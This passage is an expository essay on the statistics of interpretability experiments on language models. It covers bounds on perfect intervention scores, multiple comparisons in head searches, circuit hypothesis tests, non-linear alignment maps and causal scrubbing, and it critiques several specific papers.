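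A researcher could also try the opposite intervention, saving the three heads' outputs after a correct solution and inserting them after a wrong attempt. If the model then wrote "this works", the result would be harder to explain as damage, because random damage is unlikely to produce such a specific and unusual verdict. Lee and colleagues don't report this test, or any test of how the ablation affects other tasks.

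### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even damage that is specific to one task can be misleading about what a component does. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the processor in several early home computers. Its workings are fully known because engineers designed it. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors to test whether methods from neuroscience could reveal how it works.

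"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, which could mislead someone into calling one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor".

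Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors help carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none of them is specific to a game. A transistor may turn out to be necessary for just one of the three games because the other two happen not to need the operation it supports. A fourth game might need it too. More careful removal wouldn't correct the mistake, because the simulation already removes one transistor and nothing else.

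The same could be true of the verification heads. If someone removed them and the model could still translate sentences and answer history questions, general damage would be unlikely. But the heads might do something simpler than verification, such as detecting that a number has occurred before, which translation and history questions might never require.

Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single operation, for instance by making the processor repeat one calculation. For the verification heads, a researcher could use the same comparison in other tasks, such as checking whether a phone number matches one given earlier or whether a word appears twice in a list. If removing the heads disrupted these tasks as well, "matching heads" would be a better name for them.

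## How many trials does a claim of perfect success need?

An intervention that succeeds in all 50 test cases could still fail in about 7% of future cases, and one that succeeds in all 1,000 could still fail in about 0.4%. Even these limits assume that the trials are independent and that the researcher chose the heads before seeing the results. Experiments on attention heads can easily break either assumption.

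### What a perfect score rules out

Let p be the intervention's true success rate over all the prompts the researcher could have drawn. If n trials are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is pⁿ. If the true rate is 90%, the probability of a perfect score on 50 prompts is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a perfect score is strong evidence against 90%. If the true rate is 99%, the probability is about 61%, so the same score can't rule out 99%.

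The usual lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect run would have a probability of only 2.5%:

pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

This is the lower end of the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the lower end, which gives 0.05^(1/n).

If the failure rate f is small, (1 − f)ⁿ is close to e^(−fn), which equals 0.05 when fn is about 3. The one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The two-sided bound is about 3.7/n.

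| Result | Two-sided lower bound | One-sided lower bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 92.9% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| 300 of 300 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A researcher needs 368 successes without a failure to claim a failure rate of at most 1% by the two-sided standard. A limit of 0.1% requires 3,688.

Lee and colleagues tested their three heads on 300 puzzles, so a perfect score would have put the lower bound on the success rate at 98.8%. They describe the result only as near perfect. A single failure would lower the bound to about 98.2%.

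### Which trials count

The bound covers only prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. A perfect score on CountDown puzzles with three or four numbers gives no bound for puzzles with six numbers or for the same puzzles worded differently. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), rephrasing the same input can lead to substantially different circuits, and researchers can't reliably predict how steering a circuit will work on templates they haven't tried.

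Templates can also make trials dependent. Suppose an intervention succeeded on all 100,000 of Wang and colleagues' name sentences, which came from 15 templates, but its success depended only on the template and not on the names. The researcher would then have 15 independent results, and the lower bound would be 78.2%. In practice the template and the names would probably both matter, so the effective number of trials would lie between 15 and 100,000.

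Repeating a prompt can be even less informative. At temperature 0, a model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt and intervention should produce the same output, apart from tiny numerical differences. A thousand such runs amount to one observation, for which the lower bound is 2.5%. At a higher temperature the outputs would vary, but the runs would measure only how consistently the intervention works on that prompt.

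### Searching until the score is perfect

A search that stops at the first perfect score, like the one Lee and colleagues ran, can stop by luck. If switching off a set of heads has a true success rate of 99%, it has a 4.9% chance of a perfect score on 300 puzzles. A researcher who tries 20 such sets has a 63% chance of at least one perfect score if the results are independent. A set with a perfect score would still fail on three of the next 300 puzzles on average.

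The real chance would be lower, because overlapping sets tested on the same puzzles tend to succeed and fail together. A researcher can allow for the worst case with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of error by the number of sets the search could have reported. Lee and colleagues' seven orderings of 33 candidates allow at most 231 such sets. With 300 puzzles, the corrected lower bound is (0.025/231)^(1/300), or 97.0%, assuming that the orderings didn't depend on the test results. So luck in the search couldn't explain a perfect score on 300 puzzles. With only 50 puzzles, the correction would lower the bound from 92.9% to 83.3%.

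Chance affects the number of heads more than the success rate. A set of heads with a true success rate of 99% will occasionally pass all 300 puzzles and end the search early. A set with a rate of 99.9% has a 26% chance of failing at least one, in which case the search continues. With another 300 puzzles, the search might therefore have ended with two heads or five. Reporting the smallest of several results favours searches that stopped early, and researchers have a reason to do it because, as Hadad and colleagues note, the field generally considers smaller circuits more interpretable.

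The remedy is to separate the choice from the test:

1. Use one set of puzzles to choose the ordering, the stopping rule and the heads.
2. Fix the heads and the definition of success.
3. Score the heads once on new puzzles, and report the result whatever it is.

If intervening on the three heads then disabled verification on all 300 new puzzles, the 98.8% bound would apply without correction. If the researcher saw a failure and chose different heads in response, the new puzzles would become part of the search, and the final test would need another set.

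*ObserverBench* (2026) goes further than Huang's held-out test by fixing the choices made at each step before starting the next. It ranks a model's 784 heads by their attention to a target value, ablates only the top 32 on separate prompts, and keeps at most two per layer, which leaves eight. It then compares these eight with control heads on 256 new prompts. Each control shares its matched head's layer and key/value group and has a similar attention pattern and output size. Intervening on the chosen heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer much more than intervening on the controls did, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

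Controls also need enough draws. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tests whether a particular way of dividing 2,000 examples reveals real groups of heads. The division scored higher than all ten random divisions, and the paper reports the probability of such a result by chance as 0.00. Ten draws can't establish that. The standard correction, which Huang uses, is:

p-value = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

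Here B is the number of random draws and k is the number that match or beat the real result. With k = 0 and B = 10, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. The real score was also about three standard deviations above the random average, which is stronger evidence, but that standard deviation was estimated from only ten values. Lee and colleagues used five random sets of heads, so their p-value couldn't be lower than 1/6.

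### Eight even-numbered heads

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) reports that an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded in 1,000 of 1,000 trials. The model gives the wrong answer, that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, when the question comes after "Q:" and the prompt ends with "A:". It gives the right answer when the same question is simply followed by "Answer:". Sandoval used activation patching, copying the activity of the 32 attention heads in layer 10 from a run on the working prompt into a run on the failing one. A trial counted as a success if this corrected the answer.

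Sandoval then transplanted smaller sets of heads. Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads reportedly repaired the error in every trial, while seven or fewer never did. No combination of odd-numbered heads worked.

The paper doesn't explain what varied across the 1,000 trials. Sandoval used one main question, temperature 0, a fixed random seed and one prompt at a time, so that the results would be reproducible. If nothing varied, the 1,000 successes are one observation, and the reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% is meaningless. (Even for independent trials, 99.7% is the one-sided bound.)

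Some of the other numbers don't fit a deterministic experiment. Sandoval reports an error rate of 95% over 1,000 runs with the model's chat format, although identical runs should give either 0% or 100%. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for the same format is 100%. In an appendix, Sandoval compares several models using ten runs each and lists error rates such as 85% and 25%, which ten runs can't produce. Either something varied that Sandoval doesn't mention, or some of these figures are wrong.

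The number of trials is also hard to reconcile with the claim about "any" eight heads. Sandoval describes testing every combination of even-numbered heads, with 50 trials each. The 16 even-numbered heads have 65,535 non-empty subsets, so this would take about 3.3 million trials, and the odd-numbered heads would take as many again. But the paper reports over 3,000 trials in total and four to five hours of computing. Running 3.3 million trials in five hours would require about 180 per second, one prompt at a time.

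At 50 trials each, 3,000 trials would cover only 60 sets of heads. If Sandoval had drawn 60 sets of eight even-numbered heads at random and all had worked, the lower bound on the share of such sets that work would be 94.0%. That would be good evidence that most sets of eight repair the error, but up to about 770 of the 12,870 possible sets could still fail. For this claim, each different set counts as one independent trial, so repeating it 50 times adds no evidence if the model is deterministic.

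The paper also contradicts itself about what was tested and what worked:

- A heatmap shows every even-numbered head repairing the error in 100% of trials when used alone, but a table gives single heads a success rate of 0%, and the text says that seven or fewer always fail.
- The introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success. The main result is that eight are enough.
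- The main text says that the "Q:" and "A:" wording always fails, while an appendix lists it as the prompt that always works.
- Some passages describe replacing the heads' outputs, and others describe replacing their attention weights, which is a different intervention.

Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight doesn't work either. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into more interpretable features. The right answer supposedly requires five particular features, and each even-numbered head contributes to two or three of them. According to Sandoval, eight heads guarantee all five features, while seven guarantee only four.

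If one contributing head is enough to activate a feature, and any eight heads activate it, then at most seven heads do not contribute to it. A set of seven can fail to activate the feature only if it consists of exactly those seven heads. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could fail, but Sandoval reports that all of them do. A threshold on the heads' combined strength could produce this pattern, but Sandoval explicitly rejects that explanation.

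The result also didn't generalise well to other numbers. Sandoval tried five pairs, and the model already answered three of them correctly in both formats. Of the two pairs it got wrong, the transplant repaired one (9.8 and 9.11) but never the other (10.9 and 10.11). The correct count is therefore one success in two, not the 80% of pairs that the paper reports. Even if the pairs were a random sample, the 95% interval for one success in two trials would run from 1.3% to 98.7%.

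No replication seems to have appeared on arXiv. Sandoval links to the code, but the links to the saved activations and an online demo still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". A useful replication would collect a few hundred number pairs that the model gets wrong, choose the heads in advance and run each pair once. If the repair worked on all of 300 such pairs, the 98.8% bound would be justified.

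### Formal tests for circuits

A success rate with a confidence interval shows how reliably an intervention works, but not whether a random set of components would do as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents five hypothesis tests for this and related questions. It defines a circuit by its connections as well as its heads.

They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The circuits' tasks were the name task, choosing a later year ("greater-than"), continuing a repeated sequence ("induction") and filling in argument names in Python documentation ("docstring").

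| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the test | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts (40–60%) | Doesn't reject it | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its original scores | Doesn't reject it | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a random added one in over 90% of comparisons | Doesn't reject it for any connection | Induction; docstring is unclear |
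| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the model better than a random circuit does less than 90% of the time | Rejects it | All four, against random circuits up to a certain size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejects it | All four, or all but docstring, depending on the random circuits |

In the sufficiency test, the name and greater-than circuits did better than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than those with 30%. In the partial necessity test, all four passed when the random circuits contained none of the proposed connections, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

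The last two tests apply the same reasoning as the bounds above. With 100 random circuits, a proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Even if the proposed circuit beats every random one, the test needs at least 29 random circuits, because 0.9²⁸ is slightly above 5%. Lee and colleagues' five random sets would be far too few for this test.

The first three tests have the opposite problem. A circuit passes when there is no significant evidence against it, so with too little data almost any circuit passes. For example, a circuit that scored worse than the full model on all six prompts in a dataset would pass the equivalence test, since the p-value would be 0.4⁶ + 0.6⁶, or 0.051. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real difference. The four circuits' failures on the equivalence test are still informative,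 since the name circuit outscored the full model on only 24% of prompts, and the others on 3% to 10%.

The equivalence test also doesn't work for a perfect circuit. If the circuit and the model always get the same score, the circuit outscores the model 0% of the time instead of the expected 50%. This happened with two artificial circuits that Shi and colleagues compiled from known programs to check their tests. They list both as passing, but explain in an appendix that the test doesn't apply to them.

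The docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the main results but fails it in an appendix. The results are clearer for the two GPT-2 circuits, where Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the name circuit's with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a corrupted prompt, knocking out the entire model did less harm on these two tasks than knocking out the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they replaced the activations with zeros. They conclude that the harm from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

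### After the 2024 tests

Shi and colleagues' tests take the circuit as given, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out. A circuit could pass every test even though another sample of prompts would have led the researcher to a different one. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, reran the whole search each time, and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index:

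Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters, and found the circuits highly unstable. The same index works for sets of heads. Two of Lee and colleagues' seven lists contain 8 and 17 heads and share four, so they have 21 distinct heads between them and an index of 4/21, or 0.19.

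*CIRCUS* (2026) instead varies the search settings and records how often each component appears. Components that appear under most settings are less likely to be artefacts of one choice. This suits a researcher who has tried several orderings, because the frequencies use all the results, not just the smallest set.

Testing many hypotheses at once creates false positives, just as trying many sets of heads does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran 160 tests in one part of its analysis. If none of the effects had been real, about eight tests would have been significant at the 5% level by chance. The paper therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, and 38 results remained significant.

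*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a dead salmon's brain scan appeared to show responses to human emotions because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random weights, and calls Shi and colleagues' tests the closest existing version of this. If the method also finds a "circuit" in the random network, its result on the trained network is less convincing.

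A fully random network would be little use for testing verification by disabling components, because it would solve almost no puzzles and leave no eligible cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder comparisons, such as randomising one part of the network or using a partly trained version of the model. But it argues that even with these comparisons, several incompatible explanations can fit the same results equally well. More trials would narrow the confidence interval around the success rate without showing which explanation is right.

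## Can a wrong account of what the heads do still score perfectly?

A wrong account can still score perfectly, because a researcher who is right that certain heads control an answer can predict the result of every swap in the test while being wrong about what those heads compute. This happens most easily when the swaps are all of one kind, or when the heads are so close to the output that any account of them leads to the same prediction.

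### Three accounts of the same heads

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that their three heads read the target number and help the model decide whether its attempt is correct. That leaves open what the heads send to the later layers. Here are two possibilities:

- **Match:** the heads signal whether the attempt equals the target.
- **Target:** the heads deliver the target number, and later components compare it with the attempt.

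Suppose a researcher tests these accounts by replacing the three heads' outputs on one puzzle, the base, with their outputs on another, the source. The base puzzle has a target of 62, and the model has just written 62. Under the match account, the model should accept its attempt if the source attempt was correct. Under the target account, it should accept if the source's target is 62.

| Source attempt | Source target | Match account predicts | Target account predicts |
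|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | Reject | Reject |
| 35 | 41 | Reject | Reject |
| 50 | 62 | Reject | Accept |
| 28 | 28 | Accept | Reject |

If every source is a wrong attempt at a different target, as in the first two rows, both accounts always predict the same result. If the model rejected its attempt in all of 1,000 such swaps, both would score perfectly, with a lower bound of 99.6%. So would the hypothesis that any disturbance to these heads makes the model write "not". More swaps of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish these explanations, but a few like those in the last two rows would.

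A wrong account can predict the same result as the correct one for every possible swap. Suppose the heads actually send the difference between the attempt and the target, and a later component checks whether it is zero. After a swap, the model accepts if the source's difference was zero, which is exactly when the source attempt was correct. The match account therefore makes the same prediction as the difference account for every pair of puzzles, even though it is wrong about what the heads send and what the later component does. To tell the two accounts apart, the researcher would have to change only part of the heads' output or measure something other than the verdict.

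### Swaps close to the output

An experiment by Senthil Kumar shows how much the choice of variable matters. Kumar tested Wang and colleagues' account of the name task on three versions of GPT-2 small: a "condensed" circuit from a fine-tuned copy, a circuit of similar accuracy from the original weights, and the whole unmodified model. The experiment used 200 pairs of prompts for each of three random seeds. The table gives the share of pairs in which the answer changed as the account predicts.

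| What the swap replaces | Condensed circuit | Circuit from original weights | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| The same kind of signal from heads with no known role | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The name-mover swap barely distinguishes the three versions. The gap between 0.995 and 0.985 is two pairs in 200. Name movers write a name directly into the final scores, so replacing their output replaces the answer. Any account in which these heads deliver the answer therefore predicts a near-perfect score. Such a score confirms that the answer passes through these heads but reveals little about how the model chose the name.

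The S-inhibition signal only indicates which name the name movers should avoid. After the swap, the name movers still have to combine that signal with the names in the base prompt. The prediction holds only if the signal means what Wang and colleagues said it means and the later heads use it as they described, so a wrong account has more ways to fail.

The low score for the unmodified model is surprising, since Wang and colleagues developed their account by studying that model. But it doesn't mean that the account is wrong 35% of the time. Senthil Kumar swapped the same connections in all three versions, and the unmodified model has many others that may still carry the base prompt's signal. Circuit size could explain part of the gap between the two circuits for the same reason. When Senthil Kumar cut the larger circuit down to the size of the condensed one, it performed at chance in two of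 three runs. In the third, it scored 0.845 on the swap test, against 0.965 for the condensed circuit. (The second figure is above the range of 0.910 to 0.945 reported for the condensed circuit in the main test, so the two comparisons may have used different prompts.)

The controls show that the test does not give everything a high score. Heads with no known role scored at most 0.04, and a sham version, which applied the hypothesis to a task it wasn't about, scored at most 0.01. But only testing a rival account of the same heads could show whether the name-mover score supports Wang and colleagues' explanation over another, and neither control does that.

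### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether rival accounts are rare. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation by brute force.

Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One computes whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then returns true if only the first condition holds. Another computes whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then returns true if either condition holds. These algorithms use different intermediate variables, so it seems that at most one of them correctly describes a given network.

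Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly. Two candidate algorithms they tested on it both reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and each fitted in several different places in the network. When they started from circuits instead of algorithms, they found many parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of each part.

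These networks have no attention heads, and XOR of two inputs has only four cases, which gives a wrong account few chances to fail. A language task has far more possible inputs, but a language model also has far more places where an algorithm might seem to fit, too many to search them all. The result proves that perfect interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how often real head circuits have serious competing explanations.

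Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to let people predict or control the network. Someone who only wants to stop the model from accepting its solutions may not need to choose between the match and target accounts. But predicting what happens when the heads' output comes from another puzzle with the same target requires choosing, because the accounts imply opposite results.

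### When the mapping does the work

Researchers often suspect that a variable is spread across many components, so they recode the activations before swapping them. The 20-degree rotation that Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied to their AND network is a simple case. In general, researchers train a reversible function, called an alignment map, on the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. They then recode the activations with the map, swap part of the result, and convert it back.

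Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, interchange accuracy becomes meaningless. Under five assumptions, some map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the task:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
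3. In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which it computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore act as a lookup table, matching each pair of base and source inputs to activations that make the network give the same answer the algorithm would give after the swap, even if the algorithm's variable doesn't exist anywhere in the network.

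The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. Their experiments matter because they scored trained maps on held-out examples. They used the name task with four Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesis was that a variable in the middle layer records the order of the names.

A non-linear map could align the algorithm with all four models, even though only the two larger ones learned the task. It even reached 100% on randomly initialised models. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map gave near-perfect scores throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. But a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

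Trained maps can't yet fit every candidate algorithm. In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were of the same kind, either both equal or both unequal. One candidate algorithm copied the first input into a variable and did the rest in one step. It scored about 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

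How much of this applies to attention heads depends on whether the researcher trains a map. Swapping whole heads involves no trained map, only what Sutter and colleagues call an identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged. The researcher can still choose which heads to swap, but can't train a function to turn an unhelpful output into the predicted answer. The theorem therefore doesn't explain away a perfect score from whole-head swaps. It does become relevant when the researcher looks for a variable in a learned subspace of the heads' outputs, and more so the more flexible the map is.

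Whole-head swaps still do nothing to separate the match account from the difference account, which agree without any map at all.

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that the theorem applies to a method few people use. Geiger and colleagues' search for distributed variables uses linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their problem doesn't arise if maps must be linear. On this view, how a network stores a variable is part of the hypothesis, and a researcher should state it before the test. That is a good reply, but the conclusion then depends on an assumption that interchange accuracy doesn't test. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and note that these methods sometimes score above chance on random models.

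A second reply is that an explanation needn't be unique. Geiger and colleagues' own theory allows a network to have several valid high-level descriptions, much as one can describe a program by its individual instructions or by its overall steps. This reply works when the descriptions are compatible, but it is less convincing for the match and target accounts, which imply different model behavior. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) answered some earlier criticisms of causal abstraction, but Sutter and colleagues already cite both, so neither is a response to the theorem.

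The random-network comparison from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a practical safeguard. If the same kind of map also scores 100% on a randomly initialised copy of the model, the score probably comes from the map rather than from what the model has learned.

### Rankings that select different heads

A researcher has to decide which heads are important before explaining what they compute. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that this choice can depend on details that papers rarely mention. They trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They then compared two models with 1,024 heads each, an ordinary one and one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

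Sheng and Fu first scored each head by how many of a circuit's connections passed through it, and took the top ten for each task. On prompts that both models solved, the two models' lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, about the same as two lists of ten that share eight heads. But many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties in order of head number, so it tended to pick the same numbers in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

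Ranking the heads by the measured effect of intervening on each one gave an average index of 0.00585 for both mean ablation and activation patching. The average would be this value if the two models' lists shared one head on one of the nine tasks and none on the others, since (1/19)/9 ≈ 0.00585.

Separately trained models could use the same mechanism in differently numbered heads, because rearranging the heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Low overlap between two models therefore doesn't show that they work differently. Comparing rankings within one model avoids this problem. Sheng and Fu checked how many of the ten heads chosen by connection count were among the 100 with the largest intervention effects. The table gives the total results for nine tasks.

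| Ranking by intervention | Ordinary model | Model with 75% zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| Activation patching | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 |
| Expected from random heads | 8.8 of 90 | 8.8 of 90 |

The rankings agree more often than chance, but roughly half to two-thirds of the heads chosen by connection count were outside the top 100 for measured effect. Some of these may be redundant heads that matter only when others are missing. Others may have been chosen only because of how the program broke ties. Either way, two researchers could study the same model and behaviour and explain mostly different heads.

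High overlap can also be close to what chance would produce. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on the same model, the leading groups of connections had an overlap index of 0.78 to 0.80. For the model with mostly zero weights, random selections from the available groups scored 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend reporting the scoring rule, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline with any claim that two circuits match.

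### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test changes the proposed variable and leaves the rest of the model alone. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it also tests the claim that nothing else matters. The researcher states which parts of the model carry which information, and a program then makes every replacement that the hypothesis says should be harmless:

1. Choose a reference prompt, whose correct answer will be used for scoring.
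2. For each part that supposedly carries a feature, substitute its output from a random prompt that has the same value of that feature.
3. For every part that is supposedly irrelevant, substitute its output from any random prompt.
4. Measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

Under the match account, when the model has correctly reached 62, the heads' outputs can be replaced with those from any other correct attempt, such as one that reached 28 with a target of 28. If the heads actually deliver the target number, later components will compare 28 with 62 and reject the attempt, so scrubbing will expose the mistake. Scrubbing won't expose it if the heads send the difference between the result and the target, because that difference is zero for every correct attempt.

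The researchers who developed causal scrubbing tested it on a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, which had learned to judge whether a string of up to 40 brackets was balanced. One can check this by reading the string from right to left, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the total ends at zero and never falls below zero. The first hypothesis was that two heads carried the result of checking whether the total ends at zero, and a third head carried the result of checking whether it ever falls below zero.

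They scored a hypothesis by the share of the model's loss that it recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (loss after scrubbing − normal loss) / loss with shuffled outputs

The loss was 0.0003 normally and 4.30 when the model's outputs were shuffled between strings. The last row of the table follows from about 26% of the strings being balanced and is not a result from the experiment.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
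|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Most detailed version | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Always give a 26% chance of "balanced" | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |

The method helped the researchers improve their account. When they claimed more specifically that the third head combines a separate check at each position, the score was only 77%. They had assumed that a head in the first layer attended only to the current and later brackets. When they accounted for its small amount of attention to earlier brackets, the score rose to 84%.

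The first version of the account was wrong about two of its three heads and still recovered 88%. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't have known from this score alone that anything was missing. They could see the problem in a plot of one head's effect, which showed that the head pushed the answer toward "unbalanced" on strings that passed the count but began with a closing bracket. Scrubbing is a weak test when the proposed feature nearly always agrees with the real one, because most of the permitted replacements then preserve the real feature too.

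The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. Guessing the same probability every time would recover 87%, almost as much as the first hypothesis. The intact model is very confident, so shuffling its outputs produces confident mistakes and an enormous loss, and almost anything scores well against that baseline. One of the researchers later pointed out that the most detailed hypothesis, which recovered 72%, did worse than a constant guess. It still classified 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so it had captured something, but the 72% is a poor measure of how much.

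A hypothesis can even score higher for a bad reason. Adding a claim about which earlier components supply the third head's input raised the 77% version's score to 84%, although a more specific claim permits more replacements and should usually score lower. The added replacements made the input at each position a mixture of pieces from several random strings. Some of those strings had contained a signal of imbalance that the hypothesis ignored, and the mixing diluted it.

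The researchers didn't accept this as an improvement. If the pieces were interchangeable, taking them all from the same string should have worked just as well. They suggested letting an adversary choose among the replacements that a hypothesis permits. Here the adversary would have taken all the pieces from the same string, and the score would have gone back to 77%.
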